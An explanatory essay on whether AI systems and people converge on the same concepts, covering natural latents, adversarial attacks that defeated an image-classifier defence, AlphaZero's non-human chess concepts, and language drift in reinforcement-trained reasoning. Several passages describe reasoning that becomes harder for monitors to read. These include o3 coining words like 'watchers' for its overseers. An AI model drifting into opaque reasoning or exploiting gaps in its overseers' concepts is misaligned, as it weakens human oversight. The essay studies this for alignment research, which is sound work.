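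Stakenborg's doubts about a unified set of concepts come from how physical theories connect. As the wavelength of light shrinks, wave optics is supposed to turn into ray optics. But where rays bunch together, as in the bright curve at the bottom of a coffee cup, ray optics predicts infinite brightness. Wave optics predicts a finite brightness surrounded by fine fringes, which ray optics can't describe. Mathematicians call this kind of limit singular because the theory at the limit differs in kind from the theory just short of it. She finds the same thing elsewhere. As one approaches classical physics, quantum interference oscillates faster and faster instead of fading away, and it disappears only when someone averages it out. And physicists had to rewrite Newton's theory of gravity in a geometrical form before they could say precisely how Einstein's theory reduces to it.

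She infers that concepts learned at one scale may not transfer to another, and that a learner with data from every scale might end up with a patchwork. That is a good argument against expecting one unified representation of reality. It is a weaker argument against natural latents, because the theory already gives different latents for different parts of the world, as with the pistons that share pressure but not temperature. Different learners could also end up with the same patchwork, just as aliens who studied optics would presumably observe the same fringes.

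### A guarantee from nature or a fact about training

Stakenborg's most useful contribution for alignment is to distinguish two reasons for optimism. One is that nature fixes the concepts, in which case the guarantee extends to systems that nobody has built yet. The other is that models have human concepts because they learn from human data, but developers could change how they train models next year. She asks people whose safety plans rely on convergence to say which reason they mean.

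The difference affects how far to trust today's interpretability results. Researchers have found similar detectors for edges and curves in many vision networks, but these are close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of an image, so their similarity is little evidence that networks share a concept like "dog". Stakenborg also suspects that people notice the tidy features they recognise more than the messy ones, such as a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

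She expected systems to stay in the human basin for now, partly because AI agents lost coherence on long projects and so couldn't run experiments and gather their own data. That barrier looks weaker now that agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, also adds training data that no person wrote.

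### Sharks, dolphins and apples

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Jan Kulveit (2026) draws on biology to reach a similar position. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike, although their ancestors were very different, because all of them had to move fast through water without wasting energy. Biologists call this convergent evolution. But the shared shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look very different from sharks.

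Kulveit likewise expects learners to converge on similar concepts when they have similar data, face similar pressures, try to do similar things and have a limited range of solutions available. Some of these pressures are nearly universal. Computation always takes resources, so every learner gains from compressing its data. Treating an apple as a single object instead of a mass of atoms saves so much computation that Kulveit expects animal brains, vision models and even video codecs to do it.

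Learners can share an environment to different degrees. The same physics applies everywhere in the universe, so aliens should discover arithmetic, geometry, and cause and effect. Aliens who live at roughly our scale, among things that weigh kilograms and events that last seconds, should also have concepts like liquid, container and tool. Senses matter too, because a creature that relies on sonar will form some concepts that a sighted one doesn't. We should expect only learners that study humans or learn from human data to form concepts like chair, money and promise.

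This account predicts less than Wentworth's. Kulveit regards natural latents as one important source of convergence, in cases where the world itself supplies a stable summary. But finding that two similar systems share a concept doesn't show whether it comes from the world or from the similar pressures on them. Convergence that comes from similar pressures may be fragile, because two learners may agree about almost everything they ordinarily encounter and then disagree when a person or process optimises hard against one learner's version of the concept.

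Optimisation is much more likely than ordinary testing to find cases where a network and a person disagree. Suppose they disagree about one image in a million. A test on 1,000 random images has about a 0.1% chance of including any disagreement. A search through ten million images will include about ten, and if it selects the image the network considers most apple-like, it may well select one of them. Kulveit's main worry is that a model's concept of "good" could fail in this way, which "Whether a learned concept of human values can safely guide a powerful system" discusses.

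### Clouds, mountains and a broken defence

Kulveit's main evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier labels ordinary pictures as people would, but an attacker can make it label an apple as a toaster by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) attributes this to how networks learn. A person sees an object from many distances and angles, through constantly moving eyes, while a network is given a still picture and a label. The resulting concepts agree in most cases, but an attacker can search for the exceptions.

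They tried to make the network's input more like what a person sees. They took 32-pixel-wide pictures from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred), and made copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. They added noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour, then gave the network all four copies at once. They also combined the classifications from several of its layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's classification from dog to car usually leaves the middle layers' classifications unchanged.

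The standard attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. At that strength, even ten ordinary networks voting together get almost everything wrong. The new input format alone raised accuracy under attack to 41% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100. Adding votes from the layers and combining several versions of the network raised it to 72% and 48%, close to the best existing result on CIFAR-10 and above the best on CIFAR-100.

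The pictures impressed Kulveit more than the scores did. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered an image to change how the network classified it, the changes made sense to people. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow, and turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. Starting from a plain grey square, they also produced a picture of an apple that two other networks classified as an apple. Pictures made the same way from those two networks worked only on the network they came from. Kulveit concludes that learners trained on internet images converge on the human concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if their design makes them treat objects consistently across scales.

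The scores turned out to be too high. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the network with the published code and attacked it again. An attack usually follows the gradient, the direction of change that most increases the network's error. The added noise and the voting rule made this network's gradient so erratic that standard attacks failed to find images that would fool it, even though small changes to an image could still do so. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many samples of the noise, created attack images using a copy of the network with a simpler voting rule, and then tested those images on the real network.

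| Accuracy of the retrained network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Strongest attacks by Zhang and colleagues | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These are the corrected figures. In an earlier version of the re-evaluation, Fort found a bug that had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

Kulveit doesn't mention the re-evaluation, which strengthens the claim that agreement on ordinary pictures can hide disagreement, because this holds even for a network built to see more as people do. It also weakens the claim that the right design produces human-like concepts. The cloud and the elephant came from attacks that could change each colour value by up to 128, sixteen times the limit in the robustness tests. When changes can be that large, the network's concept of a dinosaur has features that people recognise, but the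 concept's boundary still passes very close to ordinary pictures, in directions that people can't see. Zhang and colleagues say that, for defences in general, changes that look meaningful to people are not reliable evidence of robustness. They still consider using several resolutions a good way to visualise and generate images.

The experiment also doesn't cleanly separate the effects of design and data. Kulveit treats the multiple resolutions as part of the architecture, but they also give the network more views of each object, along with noise and jitter. A defender of the physical view could say that real objects keep their identity at different distances, and that ordinary training pictures leave this out. On that reading, the network's concepts became more like ours because it got better information about the world.

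### A game with 36 pixels

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood asks what would count as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth expects a wide range of minds to converge on the same concepts, so two systems with different concepts should count. But whenever Harwood imagines such a pair, a defender can point to a difference in their senses, surroundings, limitations or goals. If the hypothesis applies only to systems that are alike in all these ways, it is close to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

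Harwood illustrates the last two differences with a game on a six-by-six board of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor and flips pixels, scoring points for black ones in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program with unlimited memory could list what to do at each of the 36 positions, but one that has to be short will sort the positions into "top half" and "bottom half", which are abstractions. A second player with the same board and memory limit but a different goal, a white border and a black centre, will need "border" and "centre" instead.

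One reader of Stakenborg's essay informally reported a similar effect of limited memory in a real network. When the network could memorise its training text, it reached 97% accuracy on that text, but nothing it learned transferred to new text. When a network of the same design had far too much text to memorise, its accuracy fell to about 43%, but it sorted novels it had never seen into coherent groups.

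The defender who mentioned infrared accepted only part of Harwood's list. In the defender's view, systems must share most of their environment, but they can have different senses if they are capable enough, and they needn't share goals or constraints. It would count against the hypothesis if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals did not converge. The defender claims that each environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions. A weak or narrow system uses some of them, and a fully general one needs nearly all. A system could reason in other ways, but they would work badly. It could simulate everything at the quantum level, which would be correct but take an impractical amount of computation. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, which would take little computation but give wrong answers. To reason both correctly and efficiently, it has to use the natural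 abstractions.

The pixel game doesn't really test that claim. The board starts in a random configuration, so if the pixels are independent, no part of it gives information about any other, and a natural latent has nothing to capture. "Top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. The game shows that goals can create concepts where the world supplies none, not that they can override concepts the world does supply. Another reader suggested putting both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other, so even a player that cared only about the border would have a reason to learn "top half". A model that learns from human text could likewise have a reason to learn human concepts, because people produced nearly everything it has to predict.

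Harwood had anticipated part of this reply with honeybees, which dance to tell each other where to find flowers. People can learn what the dances mean, but it took years of deliberate study. If that counts as convergence, then systems converge when one sets out to understand the other, and "natural" is an odd word for that. A reader offered Helen Keller as evidence that very different senses can lead to the same concepts, since she was deaf and blind and still learned to speak. But Keller learned from people who already had the concepts, so her case is at least as much evidence that shared concepts come from shared human data as that they come from the physical world.

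Defenders of this view can explain away almost any difference between two systems' concepts by saying that one system isn't capable enough yet. That may be correct, but people who want to supervise a model by reading its concepts have to do so at its current level of capability.

Harwood suggests ways to rescue the hypothesis. Its supporters could name concepts that survive every change of senses, constraints and goals. One reader's example was the counting numbers. Supporters could also measure how quickly concepts change as goals change. Alex Altair, who discussed the idea with Harwood, suggested that a large difference in concepts might require an exponentially large difference in goals. Harwood also proposes separating the claim that the world has an objective set of good abstractions from the claim that most minds will use them, since the first could be true without the second.

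### Whether pressures and structure are rival explanations

The first reader to respond to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* didn't see how concepts that are features of the world differ from concepts that learners come to share under similar pressures. Another reader thought the two were aspects of the same thing, giving the example of flying animals, which keep evolving wings because of the laws of aerodynamics.

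This is a sound objection to treating them as rivals. Pressure to predict well is pressure to match the world, and it could hardly keep producing the same concept if the world contained nothing for that concept to match. People still disagree about how much else the learners have to share. The first reader thought the hypothesis was worth having only if the necessary pressures are nearly universal, namely to make good predictions and to save time and memory. If learners also need similar eyes, goals or network designs, a concept may be real and still absent from the next model. Birds and dragonflies both have wings because of aerodynamics, but a diagram of one is little help in repairing the other. Similarly, a tool for reading one network's concepts may be little help in reading another's.

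The objection that clusters depend on which features one plots came up again in a further exchange. Colours that are close together under one standard coding system, for example, can be far apart under another. A supporter of natural abstractions answered that information theory avoids the problem. One can smoothly warp a plot of points from two overlapping groups until no clusters are visible, but because the warping can be undone, the points still carry just as much information about which group each came from. This answer works when one recodes each observation separately, but not for the two particles and their centre of mass, where the new description mixes the observations together.

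Researchers could settle some of this by keeping the data fixed while varying the learners' goals and designs, then keeping the learners fixed while varying the data, and seeing which concepts persist. A reader of Kulveit's essay proposed a more direct comparison, which is to have one learner label a set of examples, train another on those labels, and check whether the two agree about new cases. Many rules will fit the labels, as four different rules fit dataset A, so agreement on new cases would show that both learners favour the same rule. The new cases would have to include some that an optimiser had chosen to make the learners disagree, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network did well on ordinary pictures and the standard attacks but failed when someone searched harder for pictures that would fool it.

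## The view that training on human data is enough in practice

If a learner's concepts depend on its data, and people supply the data, a model can end up with human concepts whether or not nature favours them. Training-distribution relativity is then useful for alignment, because it gives developers a way to influence what a model learns. Someone who notices that dataset A has no red squares can add some. On this view, aliens and models trained only on cosmology don't matter much, because nobody plans to rely on them. The systems people plan to rely on are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

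Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are prominent defenders of this optimistic view. Their essay *AI is easy to control* drew several replies, including Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Optimists point out that developers choose all of a model's data, decide which outputs to reward, and can test the result in millions of situations, which gives them far more control than parents and schools have over a child. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 answered moral questions much as people do. One supporter expects models to learn human values more easily than most new skills, because examples of what people value are easy to produce.

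Some optimists say their case does not depend on future systems resembling language models. They expect it to hold wherever developers can adjust a system's internals directly during training. This argument concerns control over training in general. The argument from human data is narrower, and it is strongest for a system that learns mostly from human writing.

Human writing may also teach concepts better than a random sample of events would. Photographs of something between a cat and a dog are rare, but people often write about borderline cases because they disagree about them. Lawyers argue over whether a true but misleading statement is fraud, and friends argue over whether planning a surprise party involves lying. A model trained to predict such text gets something like the red squares missing from dataset A, often with an explanation of how people classify them. This helps only with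 cases that people have written about.

There is informal evidence that data matter more than anything else in the early stages of training. In 2023 an OpenAI employee who had trained many generative models wrote that nearly every model trained on the same dataset turned out much the same, whatever its architecture, if it was large enough and trained for long enough. Another insider has said that repeating the reinforcement learning stage on the same dataset with a new random seed gives a model a slightly different personality. Both remarks could be right if the first is about pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the second is about later training.

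*Quick takes on AI is easy to control*, another response to Pope and Belrose, objects that a model's success within the range of its training data doesn't show that it will succeed outside that range, which is much harder. The objection is stronger if the human share of the data is shrinking. In Stakenborg's terms, this optimism depends on how developers currently train models, and they are already changing their methods.

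### Training on things that nobody wrote

Reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths problems doesn't need a person to show how to do them. Self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, doesn't need human demonstrations either. xAI reportedly used as much computation on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining.

Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* considers this a likely way for behaviours and goals to pass from one generation to the next, though it notes the objection that developers select most of this text because it leads to correct answers, not for the values it expresses. A model with human concepts will tend to pass them on through its writing, but it will also pass on any changes to them, and developers who check only whether the answers are correct won't notice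 those changes.

### Chess concepts that people didn't have

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. This is reassuring if human data is lost, but it supports the other two views more than this one, because the rules of chess and the pressure to win were enough to produce the concepts. Honesty and welfare have no equally definite rules or objectives.

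AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that people lacked. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted some of these concepts and taught them to grandmasters. They first ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games varied in 7,857, about 5% fewer. Schut and colleagues took this as a sign that the layer might contain something new.

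To find individual concepts, they used the fact that AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before it moves. They compared the continuation it chose with one that it rated lower. If z⁺ₜ is the network's activation at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activation at the same step of the other, they looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step. A vector like this picks out something that the chosen plan has more of throughout. They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.

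Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each candidate, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, a step that eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on others to check that it could learn the concept. Finally, they kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games represented better than human games did, which removed 27.1% of those remaining and left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

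Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched AlphaZero's move after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
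| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an opposing pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, and comes out better only because the pawn has advanced. Otherwise it would be losing. Schut and colleagues could explain this plan, but found it harder to say exactly what it had in common with the other puzzles for the same concept.

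The grandmasters' improvement might not come entirely from learning the concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed them to look for strange moves, though Schut and colleagues think players this strong do that anyway. Schut and colleagues also taught the concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero, which worked better than training those versions on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison with the grandmasters.

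Even so, the results suggest that people can learn at least some non-human concepts, though the conditions were favourable. The learners were among the best players in the world, and a stronger program could mark their answers. Schut and colleagues also selected concepts partly because another network could learn them, so the players' success is weak evidence about whether people could learn the concepts that weren't selected.

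AlphaZero also shows that having human concepts isn't enough for oversight. It has many human concepts, but some of its best moves depend on other concepts. A monitor that tracked only the value of the pieces would have flagged the queen sacrifice as a blunder. The argument from human data therefore works only if models keep using human concepts in important decisions.

### Whether written reasoning drifts from ordinary language

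Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Changes in how they write are easier to observe than changes in their concepts. Researchers call a departure from ordinary human usage "language drift". Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that you can tell reinforcement learning is working properly when models stop reasoning in English.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why this might happen. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answer correct. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, also constrains the reasoning. They define drift as D(P‖π), the KL divergence of the model's distribution π over reasoning and answers from the human distribution P, averaged over prompts. They prove that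 drift has no upper limit under this kind of reinforcement learning but a finite one under supervised fine-tuning.

They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers must accept more drift to keep advancing. The theorem is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because its measure of drift includes the model's answers as well as its reasoning. Suppose a model writes exactly the reasoning that people would, and that people then answer correctly nine times in ten. If the model answers wrongly one time in a thousand, its drift is about 0.5 bits. At one in a million it is about 1.5 bits, and it keeps growing as errors become rarer, even though the reasoning stays the same.

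Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers are enough for the theorem. They reply that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that gives typical human reasoning and then the right answer must be using the words differently. But the model could instead write a correct argument in plain English, which people may be able to follow even if they rarely produce such an argument themselves.

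Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small models on school maths problems, using reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, with five random seeds for each combination. To measure readability, they showed other models part of the reasoning without the question and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. A negative score in the table means reinforcement learning produced less readable reasoning than supervised fine-tuning.

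| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Readability to other kinds of model | Readability to the same model trained with other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it often kept writing new questions after answering. Much of its training consisted of learning to stop after the answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to read, even for copies of the same model trained on the same problems. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model discovers new behaviour, and that its direction differs each time.

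That inference rests on one model that drifted little and two that drifted more, all with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The supervised models learned from tidy written solutions, so some of the difference may come from clearer reasoning. One of the reinforcement-trained models confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could be a change in meaning or an ordinary mistake.

Other work confirms that models can give good answers without readable reasoning. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, several training setups produced accurate maths models whose reasoning contained nonsensical fragments, especially when the models chose their words more randomly during training. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* examined 85,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and found that the reasoning of the best performers helped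 weaker models least. This could happen without any change in language if strong models skip steps that weaker readers need.

The best-known large model with unusual reasoning is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reported in 2026 that some terms became more common and changed meaning during o3's reinforcement learning. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight and grading. Researchers noticed this only after extensive reading by hand.

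People disagree about whether o3 is typical. In a discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about models' written reasoning, one participant argued that reinforcement learning changes the meanings of words unless developers prevent it. Another replied that models from many other companies, including some more capable than o3, reason in fairly ordinary English. The first said those companies may have trained their models to be readable, and the second asked what evidence could then count against the claim.

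The measurements in that discussion are inconclusive. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that 0.55% of the word fragments in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. But the foreign words often made sense in context, and bilingual people mix languages too. The repeated strings of irrelevant words in o3's reasoning apparently came mostly from later safety training on written examples, the kind of training Sullivan and Koller expect to limit drift.

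Even clear cases of drift in a model's language are only indirect evidence about its concepts. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. A model that writes "watchers" for its graders is also using an odd word for a familiar idea. A changed concept behind a familiar word would be harder to detect, because a model could go on using "honest" in fluent English while applying it to a different set of cases.

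### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words for machine concepts. They doubt that larger models will come to share all our concepts, and expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people. The gap doesn't have to widen, because a machine can outperform people through computing power or by reasoning in new ways with familiar concepts.

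Hewitt and colleagues worry that familiar labels hide differences between human and machine concepts. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

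To try the idea, researchers added new words to a language model and trained only the numbers that represent those words, using examples of preferred responses. One new word let them control the length of responses, and another made responses more varied. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good response, so that people could use it in prompts and study the results.

Length is an easy case because anyone can count words. A new word for a kind of deception would depend on labelled examples, as a probe does, and examples like those in dataset A would leave its meaning just as ambiguous. Hewitt and colleagues accept that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it. The grandmasters improved by studying examples, without any new words, and it was still hard to explain what the examples had in common.

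### Whether later training keeps human concepts

The argument from human data holds only if later training preserves the concepts a model learned from human text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining. It attributes some of this resistance to pretraining's large share of data and computation, so the effect could weaken as that share falls.

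Earlier training can also determine how a model generalises from later examples. Anthropic trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences. The documents cited affordability for one model and pro-American values for the other. Both models then trained on identical examples of cheese preferences, but each generalised according to the value in its own documents. As with dataset A, the examples fitted more than one rule, and the earlier training determined which one each model learned. Training on human text might likewise determine what a model learns from later rewards.

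OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives a reason for caution. Training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI affected a model's behaviour in tests similar to those documents, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on either kind of document had about the same alignment scores.

These experiments measure behaviour, and a model's behaviour can stay the same while its concepts change. A more direct test would compare how a model sorts difficult cases before and after reinforcement learning, especially cases where sorting them differently would earn more reward. For example, if graders reward reports that persuade them, the test could use cases near the boundary between persuading and deceiving. Even ordinary chat training can change how a model represents truth, as "Whether tools for reading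 human concepts in models work beyond the data they were built on" discusses.

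## Whether the mathematical guarantees hold when two learners have seen different data

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables. Real learners never quite do, because even two large samples from the same source contain slightly different frequencies. The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth told a reader of their 2025 paper that they aren't always robust to approximate agreement in prediction. He and Lorell had published a counterexample the year before. The reader had pointed out that if the theorems were robust in this way, and a superintelligence predicted some part of the world only a little better than people do, people's concepts for that part would have to correspond approximately to some of its own.

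### A million-bit channel

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) gives a counterexample that uses a communication channel. The input, X₁, is a string of a million random bits, and the output, X₂, is also a million bits long. Under the distribution P₀, the channel works and X₂ is a copy of X₁. Under Q₀, the channel is broken and X₂ is random and independent of X₁.

Alice is nearly sure that the channel works, and Bob is nearly sure that it's broken. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion:

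P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀ (Alice)

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀ (Bob)

To find D(P‖Q), suppose the channel works. Alice gave the observed pair of strings a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, because the input could have been any of 2^1,000,000 strings and she expected the output to match it. Bob gave the pair 2⁻⁵⁰ times that probability, because he thought the channel was so unlikely to work. The ratio is 2⁵⁰, so its logarithm is 50 bits. If the channel is broken, Bob gave the pair a probability of about 2^−2,000,000 and Alice gave it 2⁻⁵⁰ times as much, so D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits.

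Such a strong disagreement adds only 50 bits of loss because the data soon resolve it. Bob expects each output bit to match the input half the time, so each match is one bit of evidence that the channel works. If it does work, he thinks the two hypotheses equally likely after 50 matches, and soon afterwards he predicts the rest of the million bits as well as Alice does. If the channel is broken, Alice will probably see a mismatch within the first few bits. A working channel can't produce one, so she changes her mind at once.

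Their natural latents are nevertheless as different as they could be. Alice can use X₁ itself, which mediates exactly. She can also recover it from X₂, except in the one case in 2⁵⁰ where the channel is broken and she is missing all million bits. Her average uncertainty is therefore about 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly 2⁻³⁰ bits, which is a billionth of a bit. Bob can use an empty latent, with only one possible value. It can be recovered from either string, and it leaves unexplained only the information that Bob expects the strings to share, again about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are therefore natural to an extremely good approximation, but no function could turn Bob's into Alice's, because his contains none of the million bits in hers.

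If the channel has N bits and the other hypothesis has probability 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, the KL divergences are about M, and the latents differ by N bits. When M is 50 and N is 2⁴⁰, the latents differ by about a trillion bits, while the KL divergences are about 50 and the errors are below a thousandth of a bit. This rules out the theorem Wentworth and Lorell had wanted, that the agents' natural latents differ by at most a modest multiple of the KL divergence between their predictions.

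### Whether 50 bits is a small difference

A natural response is that Alice and Bob aren't close at all, since they disagree about almost every pair of strings they could see. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that a KL divergence of this size may not mean that two distributions are similar.

An alternative measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two distributions, then draws an observation from the chosen one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average number of bits the observation gives about which distribution was chosen. For Alice and Bob this is almost 1, the highest possible value, because anyone who compares the strings can tell which distribution they came from. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, used this measure to recover a result that had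 failed under KL divergence, but was unsure whether to switch the whole theory to it.

Switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence would not be enough to keep the latents similar. Suppose one agent is certain that the channel is broken, and another thinks there is a 1% chance that it works. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is only about 0.005 bits. But the second agent has a natural latent that equals the copied string when the strings match and is blank when they don't. This latent holds about 10,000 bits on average, while the first agent's holds none. The KL divergence does reflect this difference, since it is also about 10,000 bits in one direction. A reader of Lorell's post defended KL divergence, arguing that it measures what a mind loses by predicting with the wrong distribution and that minds should care about this loss. A reader of the counterexample wanted a measure based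 on action, so that two worlds would count as close if the same plans worked in both.

That second reader also doubted that real datasets differ in the way P and Q do. Two slightly different training sets, or a language model's text and a person's experience, are presumably close in some sense that a working channel and a broken one are not. This seems right for most of what a model learns, but less certain for rare hypotheses that would change a great deal if true. Some things people want to monitor for, such as a systematic attempt to deceive them, are of that kind.

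There is also evidence of the problem outside invented channels. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, for a certain class of machine learning models, a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar representations. Two models can both be arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have entirely different representations. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 showed dissimilar representations despite performing about equally well, through a mechanism like the one in the proof. The paper also defines another distance between distributions and proves that when it is small, the representations match up to an invertible linear transformation. These results concern how networks encode information more than which concepts they have, but they are consistent with the suspicion that KL divergence is the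 wrong measure.

Another reply accepts the counterexample but denies that it's a defect. Suppose neuroscientists have two competing theories of how to predict brain activity, and a short paper reports an experiment that decides between them. Anyone who reads the paper should change their concepts a great deal, although it contains far less information than a brain. They might even be right to do so after reading only the abstract and the authors' names. Another reader compared this to a phase change, such as water freezing, and said only that we would like such points to be rare.

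Bob should adopt Alice's concept after 50 matches, but those 50 bits of evidence are enough to make a translation of his earlier concepts useless to anyone relying on it. The same problem affects a scheme that a reader of the 2025 paper suggested. A person and an AI would first agree in their predictions. The AI would then gather information, and the person would work out what they wanted to know from its updated latent without seeing the observations. Wentworth replied that updates of this sort are where he would expect the lack of robustness to cause trouble.

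Perhaps realistic agents wouldn't form a single latent for such a mixture. People who are torn between two incompatible theories usually keep both sets of concepts and try to find out which theory is true, rather than averaging the two. If Alice and Bob do this, each has one set of concepts for a working channel and another for a broken one, and they differ only in how likely they think it is that the channel works. That would make translation much easier, but it depends on both agents dividing their uncertainty in the same way, which the naturality conditions don't require.

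### Resampling the observations

Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. Alice and Bob each have other natural latents, and some of these resemble each other more closely. To construct one, an agent starts with an observed input string and output string. It draws a new input from its own beliefs about the input given the observed output, then draws a new output in the same way given the observed input. The latent consists of the two new strings.

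For Alice, both new strings are nearly always copies of the original message, while for Bob they are nearly always noise, so the amount of information in the two latents still differs by about a million bits. But if Bob's two new strings were identical, he would conclude, as Alice does, that the channel had worked and that this string was the message. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* puts the remaining disagreement, over what each value of the latent implies about the observations, at about 100 bits.

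In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that something similar holds in general. They resample each of n variables given all the others, and compare the rules by which the two agents generate their latents from the observations. The average KL divergence between those rules is at most

n × D(P‖Q).

Each new draw uses an agent's prediction of one variable given the rest. Two agents' predictions of this kind can't diverge more, on average, than their predictions about all the variables together. There are n draws, so the divergences add up to at most n times the divergence over all the variables. With two strings and a divergence of 50 bits over both, the bound is 100 bits.

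Wentworth and Lorell call the bound mediocre because of the factor n, the number of observables. If the observables were a thousand patches of an image, the latents could differ a thousand times as much as the predictions. They think the factor can be improved a lot, and suggest working with only a few variables at a time until it is.

A deeper weakness is that the repair is judged by KL divergence, the same measure that made Alice and Bob look close to begin with. Suppose the two new strings come out different, as Bob's nearly always do. Bob learns almost nothing from this about the observed strings, which could still be anything. If Alice used the same values with her own probabilities, she would conclude that the observed pair was almost certainly one of three combinations of those two strings. This difference counts as about 100 bits, so the two agents may agree "to within 100 bits" and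 still interpret the same value quite differently.

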